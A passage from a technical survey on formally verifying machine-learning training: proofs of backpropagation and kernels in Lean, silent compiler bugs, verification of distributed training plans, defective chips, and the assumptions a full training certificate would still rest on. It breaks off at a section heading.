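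The method also found bugs in Certigrad. Selsam and colleagues first wrote a simple, slow version of backpropagation, starting from a function that always returned zero and using the unfinished proof to work out what to add. They then wrote a faster version that stores intermediate results. The new code was short, but while trying to prove it equivalent to the slow version, they found two errors in it, one conceptual and one syntactic.

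The proof also revealed conditions missing from the specification, such as that certain functions must have derivatives and certain integrals must exist. The theorem guarantees nothing about a model that violates these conditions, so the researchers wrote a program that tries to prove that a given model meets them.

They used it on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few random numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. On two processor cores, the loss fell at the same rate as in TensorFlow, and each pass through the data took 7% longer. The proof added nothing to the running time because Lean checks it once, before training.

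Certigrad gets much of its speed from Eigen, a C++ library that does the matrix arithmetic. Nobody had proved Eigen correct, so a bug in its matrix multiplication could produce wrong gradients without contradicting the theorem. The theorem is also about real numbers, but the program uses floating-point numbers.

Selsam and colleagues assumed the basic rules of calculus instead of proving them, which is risky because one false assumption can make any statement provable. For example, if the rule $x/x = 1$ omits the condition $x ≠ 0$, it can be used to prove that 0 = 1: 0 = 0 × 1 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1. Their early drafts left out some conditions of this kind. Adding them later changed the theorem but not the code.

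Programs that use randomness are hard to reason about because each random draw adds another integral. *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2020) avoids much of this by drawing all the random numbers in advance. Suppose a program picks a coin's bias at random and then tosses the coin. Given two random numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ between 0 and 1, the bias is $u_1$ and the coin lands heads if $u_2$ is less than $u_1$. The program is now an ordinary function of two numbers, which Lean can evaluate step by step.

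Tristan and colleagues used this to prove a fairness property of a statistical model and a textbook theorem about learning simple threshold classifiers. In the process, they found errors in several published accounts of the theorem. They did not prove anything about gradient training, and the trick would help less with the gradients of a language model. If the random numbers are fixed, a small change in the weights usually leaves the sampled token the same and occasionally switches it, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

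### TorchLean

George and colleagues cover a much wider range of models with TorchLean, which has an interface like PyTorch's. As in Dex, a tensor is a function that accepts only valid positions, so its shape is part of its type. The parameters and their gradients have the same list of shapes, so an optimiser can't pair a weight matrix with a gradient of a different shape.

Researchers who verify neural networks usually train a model in one program, export it to another format and analyse the exported copy. If the export changes the model, the proof may not apply to the model that was trained. TorchLean uses a single computation graph for running the model, differentiating it and proving things about it. Each node is one operation, and each intermediate value has exactly one definition. Because the graph has no cycles, a network that repeats a step must do so a fixed number of times, and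 TorchLean writes out every repetition.

The central theorem is about backpropagation on such a graph $G$ with input $x$:

$$\text{backprop}(G,x,s) = \big(D[\![G]\!](x)\big)^{\top} s$$

$[\![G]\!]$ is the function that the graph computes, and $D[\![G]\!](x)$ is its table of slopes at $x$, with a row for each output and a column for each input. The symbol $\top$ swaps the rows and columns. The seed $s$ sets how much each output counts. A loss has one output, so the seed is 1 and the result is the gradient.

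Suppose a graph has inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 5$ and outputs $x_1x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$. The rows of its table of partial derivatives are (5, 2) and (1, 1). With a seed of (1, 10), backpropagation should return the first row plus ten times the second, which is (15, 12).

The proof builds the graph one node at a time. When several later nodes use the same value, the code must add their contributions to its slope. In $x \times x$ at $x = 3$, each use of $x$ contributes 3, so the slope is 6. If the code overwrote the first contribution with the second, it would return 3 and the proof would fail.

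The theorem assumes that the derivative rule for each basic operation is correct, so each rule needs its own proof. George and colleagues proved the rules for matrix products, convolutions, softmax, layer normalisation, cross-entropy, pointwise KL losses and many other operations. TorchLean can run a GPT-style model, but its derivative theorem does not yet cover complete GPT models or the blocks in which each token can draw only on earlier ones.

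### Real numbers and 32-bit numbers

The backpropagation theorem is about real numbers. Lean has built-in floating-point numbers, but their arithmetic runs in compiled code that Lean's proof checker can't examine. George and colleagues therefore defined floating-point arithmetic inside Lean in two ways. One definition computes each operation exactly and then rounds the result. The other reproduces the 32-bit format bit by bit, including infinities, negative zero and NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid operation such as 0/0). They proved that the two definitions agree on basic arithmetic as long as no infinity or NaN appears.

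The rounding definition is useful for error bounds. If two numbers are each within 0.01 of their exact values, their computed sum differs from the exact sum by at most 0.02 plus the error of one more rounding. Bounds like this can be chained through an entire network.

However, a bound on the size of errors would not have exposed the biased rounding in FlashAttention that made GPT-2 training runs diverge. Each error was within the limit for correct rounding, but too many were in the same direction. Ruling this out would take a theorem about the average error, which depends on the data.

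Running a model with the bit-level definition is extremely slow because software has to imitate every operation of the chip exactly. The proofs add no running time. In one experiment, George and colleagues refined a small neural controller by looking for inputs that violated its stability condition. A stage that took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python took about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, some 80,000 times as long. The bit-level definition is therefore suitable for checking small examples but far too slow for training a large model.

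TorchLean can call ordinary GPU kernels for speed, but nobody has proved these kernels correct. George and colleagues explicitly assume that each kernel agrees with its definition, and they test whether it does. They also prove that FlashAttention equals standard attention. TorchLean's definition of FlashAttention ignores how the kernel splits up the work and refers to standard attention, so the two are equal by definition. The theorem justifies swapping one operation for the other in a graph but, as they point out, does not prove anything about a GPU program.

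### Proofs about GPU kernels

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) address part of this gap in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*. A language model writes a GPU kernel for a PyTorch operation. Two conventional programs translate the operation and the kernel into Lean, with TorchLean supplying the definition of the operation. An automatic solver then tries to prove that both give the same 32-bit result for every input, and if it fails, the language model tries. A separate tool, VerCors, checks that the kernel's threads do not interfere with one another or access memory they shouldn't.

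The researchers tried this on 30 operations, such as ReLU, softmax and matrix products, with up to five attempts at each. With Claude Opus 5, they obtained equivalence proofs for all 30 kernels, and 22 of these also passed the safety check. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 18 and 11. They ran the experiment only once with each model, so the difference may be partly luck.

The proofs exposed differences from the specification that ordinary tests would probably miss. One of Opus 5's kernels implemented ReLU by returning 0 for inputs below zero and the input itself otherwise. Negative zero is not below zero, so the kernel returned negative zero where the specification required positive zero. In another case, GPT-5.6 Terra used a fast approximation of the exponential function instead of the standard one, then switched back when the proof failed.

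Both Lean translations treat the exponential as an unknown function, and the proof succeeds if they apply the same function to the same number. The guarantee therefore holds only if PyTorch and the kernel use the same exponential, which may not be true if one runs on a CPU and the other on a GPU.

Browne and colleagues also trust the solver and the program that translates kernels into Lean and replaces their parallel threads with a sequential calculation. The standard of equality is so strict that the specification of a matrix product includes the order of the additions. A kernel that adds in a different order for speed would fail even if the extra rounding error were harmless. A failed proof doesn't always indicate a bug. One version of the ReLU kernel matched the specification on every input, but the software couldn't find a proof.

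All 30 operations belong to the forward pass. Training also needs kernels for the backward pass, which this experiment did not include.

### Functions with corners

ReLU has a corner at zero and no derivative there, so TorchLean's theorem covers it only for nonzero inputs. Similarly, the theorem covers a logarithm only for positive inputs and a maximum only when there is no tie. At a corner, TorchLean still returns a fixed value, but George and colleagues do not claim that this value is a derivative.

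*On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) finds that the common defense of automatic differentiation at corners, that an input is almost never exactly zero, is insufficient. If one ReLU feeds into another, the first turns every negative input into exactly zero, so the second is at its corner for half of the number line. Automatic differentiation still gives the right answer here, because the first ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and the chain rule multiplies by it. The paper proves more generally that nearly all functions used in deep learning have a broader kind of derivative that obeys the chain rule even at corners.

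This kind of result establishes that automatic differentiation is correct "almost everywhere" on the real line. Lee and colleagues noticed that this guarantees surprisingly little about a computer. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, and a finite set is negligible among the real numbers, so automatic differentiation could be correct almost everywhere and still wrong at every number the computer can use. Imagine a machine that can represent only 0 and 1, and a program that computes

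$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) + \text{ReLU}(x-1) - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$$

This equals $2x - 1$, so its slope is 2 everywhere. At $x = 0$ the first pair of terms is at its corner and contributes 0 instead of 1 to the computed slope, and at $x = 1$ the same happens to the second pair. So automatic differentiation returns 1 at both points, the only inputs the machine can represent.

Real networks rarely look like this. Lee and colleagues proved that in a network with bias parameters, automatic differentiation returns the correct derivative wherever one exists. They also proved that at corners, where there is no derivative, it returns a Clarke subderivative, a generalised slope that for ReLU at zero can be anything from 0 to 1. Without biases, the result at a corner may not be a Clarke subderivative. For example, ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x) has a slope of ½ to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so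 its Clarke subderivatives at zero range from ½ to 1, but automatic differentiation returns 0.

They also bounded how common corners are in networks with biases. If the activation functions have $n$ corners in total and each parameter can take $|\mathbb{M}|$ values, then for a given input at most a fraction $n/|\mathbb{M}|$ of all parameter settings lie on a corner. For a million ReLU neurons and 32-bit parameters, the bound is about 0.02%. 16-bit parameters can take only 65,536 values, so the bound exceeds 100% and is no help.

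These proofs restrict the parameters to numbers a computer can represent but treat the calculations as exact. Corners therefore seem a minor problem for training compared with errors in the loss or the arithmetic. Some modern networks avoid most corners by using smooth functions such as SiLU, whose derivative rule George and colleagues proved for all inputs.

### Derivatives, optimisers and rewards

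Proving every derivative correct by hand would be tedious. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) presents a command that takes a function and returns its derivative, the inputs for which the derivative is valid, and a Lean-checked proof of the result. For $\log(3/x)$, it returns $-1/x$ and the condition that $x$ is not zero. The command handled all 500 randomly generated functions in a test, taking a median of 0.18 seconds each. But it works only on functions of one variable, whereas a loss depends on every weight in the model.

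The logarithm example also shows how a correct proof can fail to match a program. The condition permits negative $x$ because Lean's mathematics library defines the logarithm of a negative number as the logarithm of its absolute value. PyTorch returns NaN for the logarithm of a negative number, so the theorem, though valid, does not describe PyTorch's logarithm at $x = -1$.

Other proofs concern the mathematics of training rather than the code. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) describes a system that devised a new accelerated form of gradient descent and checked its convergence theory in 7,384 lines of Lean. The proof shows that the method converges under its stated assumptions, but an engineer could still make a mistake when programming it. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) formalises ways of turning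 logical constraints into loss functions.

For reinforcement learning, George and colleagues define the discounted return, the total future reward with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, m_t\, G_{t+1}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $m_t$ is 0 if the episode ends at that step and 1 otherwise. Suppose an episode ends with a reward of 0, the next episode in the same list has a return of 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The correct return for the last step of the first episode is 0. If a programmer forgot $m_t$, the code would compute 9, and the model would be trained on rewards from the next episode. Trying to prove that the code matches the definition would expose the error.

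They also prove facts about the Bellman operator, which updates an estimate of future reward by looking one step ahead. For example, if two estimates differ by at most 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, they differ by at most 9 after one update. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same estimate from any starting point. But these theorems don't show that a PPO or GRPO program for a language model follows the gradient of its written objective. Ruling out the errors in KL penalties and answer lengths requires a proof of that kind.

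Even a proof of that would depend on someone stating the objective correctly. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) points out that Lean can check a proof automatically, but human experts generally have to judge whether a formal statement means what was intended.

### Which theorem catches which bug?

TorchLean's backpropagation theorem takes the loss as given, so if a programmer flips the sign of the loss, the theorem guarantees the exact gradient of the flipped loss. To catch the flip, developers would have to prove either that the code computes the written loss or reward, or that the average update follows the gradient of the written objective. The second proof is closer to what Selsam and colleagues did. The table shows whether attempting each proof, using real-number arithmetic, would expose some of the errors described earlier.

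| Error | Backpropagation is correct | Code computes the written loss or reward | Average update follows the written objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped reward in the GPT-2 run | No | Yes | Yes |
| Naive average over mini-batches | No | Yes | Yes |
| $k_1$ differentiated in the loss | No | No | Yes |
| $k_3$ in the loss, where the written penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\rho)$ | No | No | Yes |
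| Gradient buffers not cleared | No | No | Yes |
| GRPO's division by answer length | No | No | Only if the written objective is the expected reward |
| Biased rounding in FlashAttention | No | No | No |

The KL estimators show why the last column matters. On average, $k_1$ has exactly the right value, so a programmer could prove that the value of the loss is correct, but not that the update is. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the average update from $k_1$ is 0, when it should be 0.198.

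A specification copied from GRPO's published formula would permit the division by length, but the proof would fail if the specification were the expected reward.

When the grader is a language model, no formula defines the correct score, so the reward code cannot be fully proved correct. Developers could still prove noninterference.

A proof can also rely on an assumption that may not hold in a real training run. The naive average is correct when all mini-batches have the same number of tokens, so a programmer who used it could complete the proof by adding that condition. The theorem would be valid, but it would not apply to a run with texts of different lengths. To guard against this, the training program could compare the token counts before each update and stop if they differ.

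## Can compilers, distributed execution and hardware be certified?

Proofs about training code usually cover only the source program. A compiler then rewrites the program for speed, a framework splits it across many chips, and the chips do the arithmetic. Any of these steps can change the result without stopping the run.

### Wrong results from compilers

PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, turns a model written in Python into fast low-level code. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li et al., 2026) examined 296 bug reports that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. In 57 of them, compiled models silently gave wrong outputs, nearly as many as the 58 about compiler crashes. One silent bug kept OLMo, a large language model, from converging during training.

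The researchers then traced 116 silent compiler bugs to their causes. Of these, 44 arose when the compiler translated or merged mathematical operations, 39 when it managed memory, and 23 when it worked out what the Python program was meant to do. The other ten had various causes, such as a compiler setting that permits unsafe arithmetic shortcuts.

One of the 23 shows why such bugs are easy to miss. A toy model steps through a stored list, so six calls should return 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. To save time, the compiler reuses earlier work if certain conditions still hold, and here it failed to check whether the model's counter had changed. Most testing tools would have missed the bug because they run a compiled model once and compare its output with the uncompiled model's, and the first output, 2, was correct.

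Five such tools together found 26 of the 77 bugs that the researchers could reproduce, but none of the 15 that arose while the compiler was interpreting the Python program. The researchers' own tool, which uses a language model to make existing tests resemble past bugs, found 23 new bugs. PyTorch's developers marked 14 of these as high priority, so serious bugs had survived the ordinary tests.

Compiler faults can also affect deployed models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault in XLA, which compiles programs for Google's TPU chips. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was 0. The model computed probabilities in BF16, but XLA ran some operations in FP32, so the most probable token could differ between two steps.

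As a simplified example, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4012, which BF16 stores as 0.4004. If one step finds a maximum of 0.4012 in FP32 and another keeps only tokens whose BF16 value is at least 0.4012, the second step discards the top token.

The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they thought they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a second fault in an operation that quickly finds the approximate top tokens. The operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault could also depend on which operations ran before or after this one, or on whether debugging tools were on.

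Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company's evaluations missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The fault occurred during inference, when deployed models answer users, not during training. But reinforcement learning also samples answers, so a similar fault in the sampling software would change what a model learns from.

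XLA has a setting, on by default, that permits extra precision, so the earlier disagreement over precision was not a compiler bug. Anyone who wants to prove that a compiler preserves a program's meaning therefore has to decide whether extra precision changes that meaning.

### What a verified compiler proves

CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, is the model case of a verified compiler. Its developers used the proof assistant Rocq to prove a theorem about every program it accepts. If CompCert turns a source program $S$ into machine code $T$, and $S$ does nothing that the C language leaves undefined, then

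$$\text{Behaviours}(T) \subseteq \text{Behaviours}(S)$$

The theorem guarantees that the machine code does only what the source program allows. It doesn't require the machine code to keep every behavior the source allows, because C sometimes leaves a choice to the compiler, such as which of two function calls in a sum to run first. Reading past the end of an array is undefined in C, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a program that does it. The theorem also wouldn't help detect a flipped sign in the source program.

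Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested this approach rigorously in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They built Csmith, which generates random C programs. A tester compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

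CompCert did much better than the other compilers. The blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the study's finding that the version under development in early 2011 was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of trying. Csmith found bugs in the middle stage of every other compiler but none in CompCert's.

Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, recalls that they found some problems in CompCert. He also points out that confidence in the compiler depends on whether its formal definitions of C and the x86 processor are correct. A proof can't show that they are, but random testing can help check them because it runs the compiled code on a real processor.

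### A verified compiler for tensors

Training code needs a compiler that handles tensors and produces fast code. *A Verified Compiler for a Functional Tensor Language* (Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) presents one for ATL, a small language. A programmer can speed up an ATL program by changing the order of its computations and where it stores intermediate results.

Changes like these are safe only under certain conditions. For example, splitting a loop over ten items into blocks of four gives three blocks with room for twelve items, and the program must not read or write the two that don't exist. ATL originally left some of its safety conditions implicit. The researchers added a type system that makes them explicit, and proved that the compiler is correct for every program that passes the type checker. The compiled programs ran about as fast as those from established compilers such as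 Halide, which is widely used for image processing.

ATL is still far from replacing PyTorch or XLA. It is a language for individual kernels, so developers would have to rewrite existing kernels in it and use other software to split the work across chips. It could express only dense kernels, which store every entry of a tensor, until *A Mechanized Algebra of Verified Data Structures for Optimizing Sparse Tensor Programs* (Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) extended it to sparse formats, which save space by leaving out zeros.

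Verifying the whole training stack would be much harder. In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical because many components depend on chip makers' closed code, and new optimisations appear so quickly that the proofs would be hard to maintain. A new stack might also be slower and incompatible with the libraries developers already use. It is easier to keep the existing software and prove properties of the changes it makes.

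### Proving a compiler's rewrite rules

XLA's algebraic simplifier replaces pieces of a computation with faster equivalents. One of its 175 rules merges a step that pads an image with zeros into the convolution that follows. The developers relied on tests and restricted many rules to cases they felt sure about. They wrote "we cowardly refuse to think about it" in a comment on the padding rule, which leaves out the harder cases.

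*TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automatically proves such rules for tensors of any size and any number of axes. Checking a few shapes isn't enough, because a rule can hold for lists but fail for tables. In the paper's example, one side of the rule keeps the first half of each axis and the other keeps every second entry. Both sides then set to zero every entry except those in the first position along at least one axis.

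For the list (1, 2, 3, 4), the first side keeps (1, 2) and the second keeps (1, 3), but both end up as (1, 0). For a 4 × 4 table with the numbers 1 to 16 written row by row, the first side gives the rows (1, 2) and (5, 0), while the second gives (1, 3) and (9, 0). A developer who tested the rule only on lists would have wrongly accepted it.

TensorRight handles the number of axes by working out how many it needs to check. If a rule fails on a tensor with many axes, the two sides disagree about some particular entry, and only a few axes matter to that disagreement. Removing one of the others leaves a smaller counterexample. For a rule with one input tensor, it is enough to check up to

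$$\binom{n}{2} + m$$

axes of each kind, or one if the formula gives zero. Here $n$ is the number of different places from which the rule reads the tensor, and $m$ is the number of conditions it tests. A rule that combines two padding steps reads from one place and tests two conditions, so the bound is 2. If it holds for one axis and for two, it holds for any number. TensorRight treats the length of each axis as an unknown whole number and passes the remaining question to Z3, an automatic solver.

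The system could express 121 of the 175 rules and proved 115 of those. It proved 108 in under a second each, and the slowest took 23 seconds. It also proved a more general padding rule that covers the cases XLA's developers had avoided, so a compiler can use the faster computation more often.

TensorRight's proofs treat numbers as exact. They leave out 29 rules that depend on how a tensor is laid out in memory, including those that reshape it. Most rules that add up elements needed a hint from a person. The researchers also had to restate the rules in TensorRight's own language, so a mistake in the XLA code that applies a proved rule could still produce wrong results. Proving these rules would probably not have prevented Anthropic's problem, because the fault was in the top-token operation itself.

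### Checking a plan for thousands of chips

Frameworks that split training across chips have many bugs of their own. In the three frameworks they studied, Yu and colleagues found more than twice as many wrong-output bugs in training as in inference. Lu and colleagues counted 79 bugs specific to splitting the work in Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and nnScaler, which plans the split automatically.

TrainVerify uses translation validation, which checks one translated program at a time. It takes the plan nnScaler produced for a particular run and tries to prove that, for every possible input, the plan computes the same result as the model on a single device. It doesn't try to prove that nnScaler always produces a correct plan.

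A matrix product is a good small example. Each entry of the product multiplies a row by a column and adds up the results. To split this between two chips, the framework gives each chip half of the row and half of the column:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_k b_k = (a_1b_1 + a_2b_2) + (a_3b_3 + a_4b_4)$$

With the row (1, 2, 3, 4) and the column (5, 6, 7, 8), the first chip gets 17 and the second gets 53. They exchange these partial results and add them to get 70, the same result as on a single chip. If the plan left out the exchange, the first chip would continue with 17. A solver that works with symbols instead of numbers can prove that the two-chip and single-chip results are equal for all real inputs. If the exchange is missing, the solver can find an input for which they differ.

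For a complete model, the formulas would be far too long for a solver. TrainVerify therefore divides both versions into short matching stages, using records of how nnScaler split each tensor. If the two versions of every stage give equal outputs for equal inputs, the whole computations are equal. The solver can check many stages at once.

The tensors are also too large to check entry by entry, but most operations apply the same formula to every entry. TrainVerify shrinks the tensors while keeping enough entries to preserve the structure of each operation. A matrix product, for example, must still add at least two terms. The TrainVerify paper proves that a result for the small tensors extends to the full-sized ones. Text length and layer width therefore barely affect the checking time, but it does depend on the number of layers and chips.

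The researchers checked plans for six models on a machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory. They did not have to run the training.

| Model | Chips in the plan | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
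| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

They also recreated 14 real bugs from the three frameworks in plans for a small Llama model, and TrainVerify detected each one within a minute. It found new bugs in nnScaler too. In one, some plans split a text between chips without splitting the data about word positions to match, so a chip that received the middle of the text would treat it as the beginning.

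TrainVerify takes the single-device model as the specification, so it can't detect a wrong loss in that model. nnScaler produces both the single-device version and the plan, so an error it made while reading the model's code could appear in both. TrainVerify also doesn't work directly with Megatron-LM, because developers who use that library write the splitting into their code instead of generating a plan.

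It represents the optimiser in a training step as a simple update on each chip, so it would probably have missed the BLOOM-176B error, which was in an optimiser library. It also doesn't cover kernels, communication libraries or the handling of memory buffers.

Developers sometimes make the split computation differ from the original on purpose. DeepSeek-V3, for example, limits which groups of chips can process each token, to reduce communication. A user can tell TrainVerify to ignore this limit, but the proof then applies to a version of the model without it.

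Other systems prove equivalence by rewriting. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) names Aerify, Entangle and Scalify, which use a structure called an e-graph to store many equivalent forms of a computation at once. They apply rules such as $2x = x + x$ to both programs and check whether the programs reach a common form. A missing rule can prevent them from proving that two equivalent programs match, and a false rule can make two different programs look equivalent. A proof like TensorRight's would help with the second problem. The paper's own system compares versions of a model written for different frameworks and searches for new rules as it runs.

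### Where real-number equality stops

The split matrix product exactly equals the original only in real-number arithmetic. Take the row (256, 1, 1, 1) and a column of ones, and suppose the chips store every partial sum in BF16. A single chip adding from left to right gets 256, because rounding removes each 1 as it is added. With two chips, the first gets 256 and the second gets 2, for a total of 258. The exact answer is 259, so splitting the work made the result more accurate.

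A checker that required identical bits would reject this correct plan. TrainVerify accepts it because it models the arithmetic with real numbers, so rounding noise can't cause a false alarm or hide a missing exchange. TTrace compares the computed values from one training step with a reference, so it needs a tolerance. But TTrace checks the arithmetic that the chips actually perform, while TrainVerify's proof would still hold if rounding made the run diverge.

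The same choice is harder for GPU kernels, because programmers write them to change the order and precision of arithmetic. The bit-for-bit standard that Browne and colleagues used for their 30 kernels in 2026 rules out reordering additions for speed. Real-number equality would allow reordering, but would also accept the FlashAttention kernel with the biased rounding. A more useful theorem would combine real-number equality with limits on the size and average of the rounding error.

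Kernels also have errors that a formula can't express. Suppose two threads add 3 and 4 to a shared total of 10. If both read the total before either writes to it, the result is 13 or 14 instead of 17. Lu and colleagues leave kernel checks to separate tools such as GPUVerify and GKLEE, which date from 2012.

A proof about a kernel's source code also assumes that the compiler is correct. Two of the 116 bugs that Li and colleagues studied came from Triton, which compiles GPU kernels.

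### Chips that miscalculate

Engineers can prove that a chip's design multiplies correctly, but not that every manufactured chip follows the design. A tiny physical defect may develop after a chip leaves the factory. Zheng and colleagues found that the usual tests miss most defective chips.

Even a very low defect rate matters in a large run. Suppose, for illustration, that one chip in 10,000 is defective and that testing removes 40% of those. A run on 8,192 chips would still have a 39% chance of including at least one defective chip.

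Developers can detect defective chips by running some of the work twice. If two chips run the same deterministic program on the same data and get different results, running it on a third can show which one is wrong. Repeating every training step would double the computation, so a developer might repeat only one in 100. But if a defective chip makes an error in one step in 1,000, catching it would then take about 100,000 steps on average.

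In data-parallel training, the developer also has to compare the gradients before the chips average them and update the weights. If one chip contributes a wrong gradient, every chip receives the same wrong average and the copies of the model still match, so checking that the copies agree would miss the error.

Matrix products have a cheaper check. If $C = AB$, then adding up the rows of $C$ must give the same result as adding up the rows of $A$ and multiplying by $B$. For example,

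$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of the product, on the right, add up to (62, 72). The rows of the first matrix add up to (4, 6), and multiplying this by the second matrix also gives (62, 72). If a defective chip returned 51 instead of 50, the product's rows would add up to (62, 73), and the check would fail. For large matrices, the check takes a tiny fraction of the work of computing the full product. Because of rounding, the developer must again allow a small difference, so the check can miss a small error.

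Redundancy works because two chips are unlikely to have the same physical defect. It doesn't help with a mistake in the chip's design or in the compiler, since identical chips running identical code would make the same error. Running the code on a different kind of processor can expose such a mistake. Anthropic reports that a short program reproduced the top-token fault on TPUs but gave correct results on CPUs.

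## What would a complete certificate still take on trust?

Existing proofs cover separate parts of a training run, from the gradient formula to the plan for splitting work between chips. A complete certificate would join them into one theorem stating that, for the run's particular data, code and machine, each update is close to the step the written objective specifies. Even that theorem would rest on assumptions, including that the written objective is the right one.

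### The theorem one would want

Let $L$ be the written loss (in reinforcement learning, minus the expected reward) and $\theta_t$ the weights before update $t$. Let $g_t$ be the gradient estimate that the source code would compute from the current batch on a single machine with exact arithmetic, and $\Delta_t$ the step that the optimiser's written rule would then take. The real machine adds an error $e_t$:

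$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \Delta_t + e_t$$

The theorem would guarantee three things at every update:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_t] = \nabla L(\theta_t), \qquad \lVert e_t\rVert \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\Delta_t\rVert, \qquad \lVert\mathbb{E}[e_t]\rVert \le \delta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta_t\rVert$$

The averages run over the random choices in that update, such as which examples the program draws. The equation on the left combines two of the four claims, that the code computes the stated loss and that the update follows that loss's gradient on average. A flipped sign or the use of the estimator $k_1$ in the loss would violate it.

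The middle condition limits everything that can go wrong below the source code. Wen and colleagues found one such error when training DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its layers split between eight chips. The chips had already summed their gradients for certain weights, and the software then added the eight identical totals together, making the gradient eight times its correct size. Under plain gradient descent, the error for those weights would be seven times the size of the correct step. Adam would cancel most of this error because it divides each gradient by its recent size. The update might then satisfy the theorem, although comparing gradients would still expose the bug.

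The theorem has to measure the error in a weight update relative to the size of the correct update, so that leaving the weight unchanged counts as an error of 100%. In the BF16 run that lost most of its updates, the correct updates were so small that rounding erased them. If the theorem allowed any error of normal rounding size, a program that never changed those weights would satisfy it.

The condition on the right limits the average error, and $\delta$ should be much smaller than $\varepsilon$. Suppose a run takes 10,000 steps of equal length, each with an error of 1%. If the errors are independent, they typically add up to about the length of one step. If they all point the same way, as they tended to in the FlashAttention failure, they add up to 100 steps.

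Many reinforcement-learning programs would violate the equation on the left by design, because they reuse old answers and limit the size of each step in ways that bias the gradient. Developers could allow for a stated amount of bias or make the modified update rule the specification. The second is easier to prove but guarantees less about the reward.

The theorem also would not guarantee that the final weights are close to those from exact arithmetic. A certificate of this kind covers each step starting from the weights the run has actually reached, so earlier differences can still grow. If every update enlarged an existing difference by 1%, 1,000 updates would multiply it by about 21,000.

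### Which links exist

| Link | Status | Furthest work so far |
|---|---|---|
| The code's average gradient is that of the written loss | Proved for some models, but not for a PPO or GRPO program | Selsam and colleagues |
| Backpropagation is exact | Proved over real numbers, but not for a complete GPT model | George and colleagues |
| The splitting plan matches the single-machine model | Proved over real numbers, one plan at a time | Lu and colleagues |
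| The compiler preserves the program | Proved for a small tensor language and for 115 of XLA's rewrite rules, otherwise tested | Arora and colleagues |
| Each kernel matches its definition | Proved for 30 forward operations, otherwise tested | Browne and colleagues |
| Rounding errors stay small | Bounds proved for 32-bit arithmetic; real training runs only tested | Wen and colleagues |
| Rounding errors average out | Studied only by experiment | Qiu and Yao |
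| The chips work as designed | Tested | Zheng and colleagues |
| The data, labels and settings are the intended ones | No complete formal statement; parts tested | Wen and colleagues |
| The written objective is what the developers want | No formal statement | None |

Even the proved links can't yet be combined, because they use different languages and different standards of equality. Browne and colleagues' kernel proofs require results to match bit for bit, while Lu and colleagues' proofs treat numbers as exact. To combine them, somebody would have to prove how far each kernel's result, in the number format the run uses, can be from the exact one.

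*TAO* (2025) checks neural-network computations using a tolerance for each operation that combines guaranteed bounds with errors measured in practice. The measured errors make the tolerance tighter, but with them this link again depends on testing.

Some links can also add assumptions. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) describes a checker for split computations that lets developers add rewrite rules for new features. Each rule they add without a proof is another assumption.

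Besides a theorem about the program, a certificate needs evidence that the developer ran that program on the stated data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that every forward pass, backward pass and weight update used data and weights that the developer had committed to. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, present a method that needs less computation. It records a fingerprint of the weights at each update and replays a random selection of updates. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Their practical version relies on obfuscated software that they assume a dishonest trainer cannot forge. Either method can show that a run applied a declared update rule, but not that the rule follows the intended objective.

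### The specification

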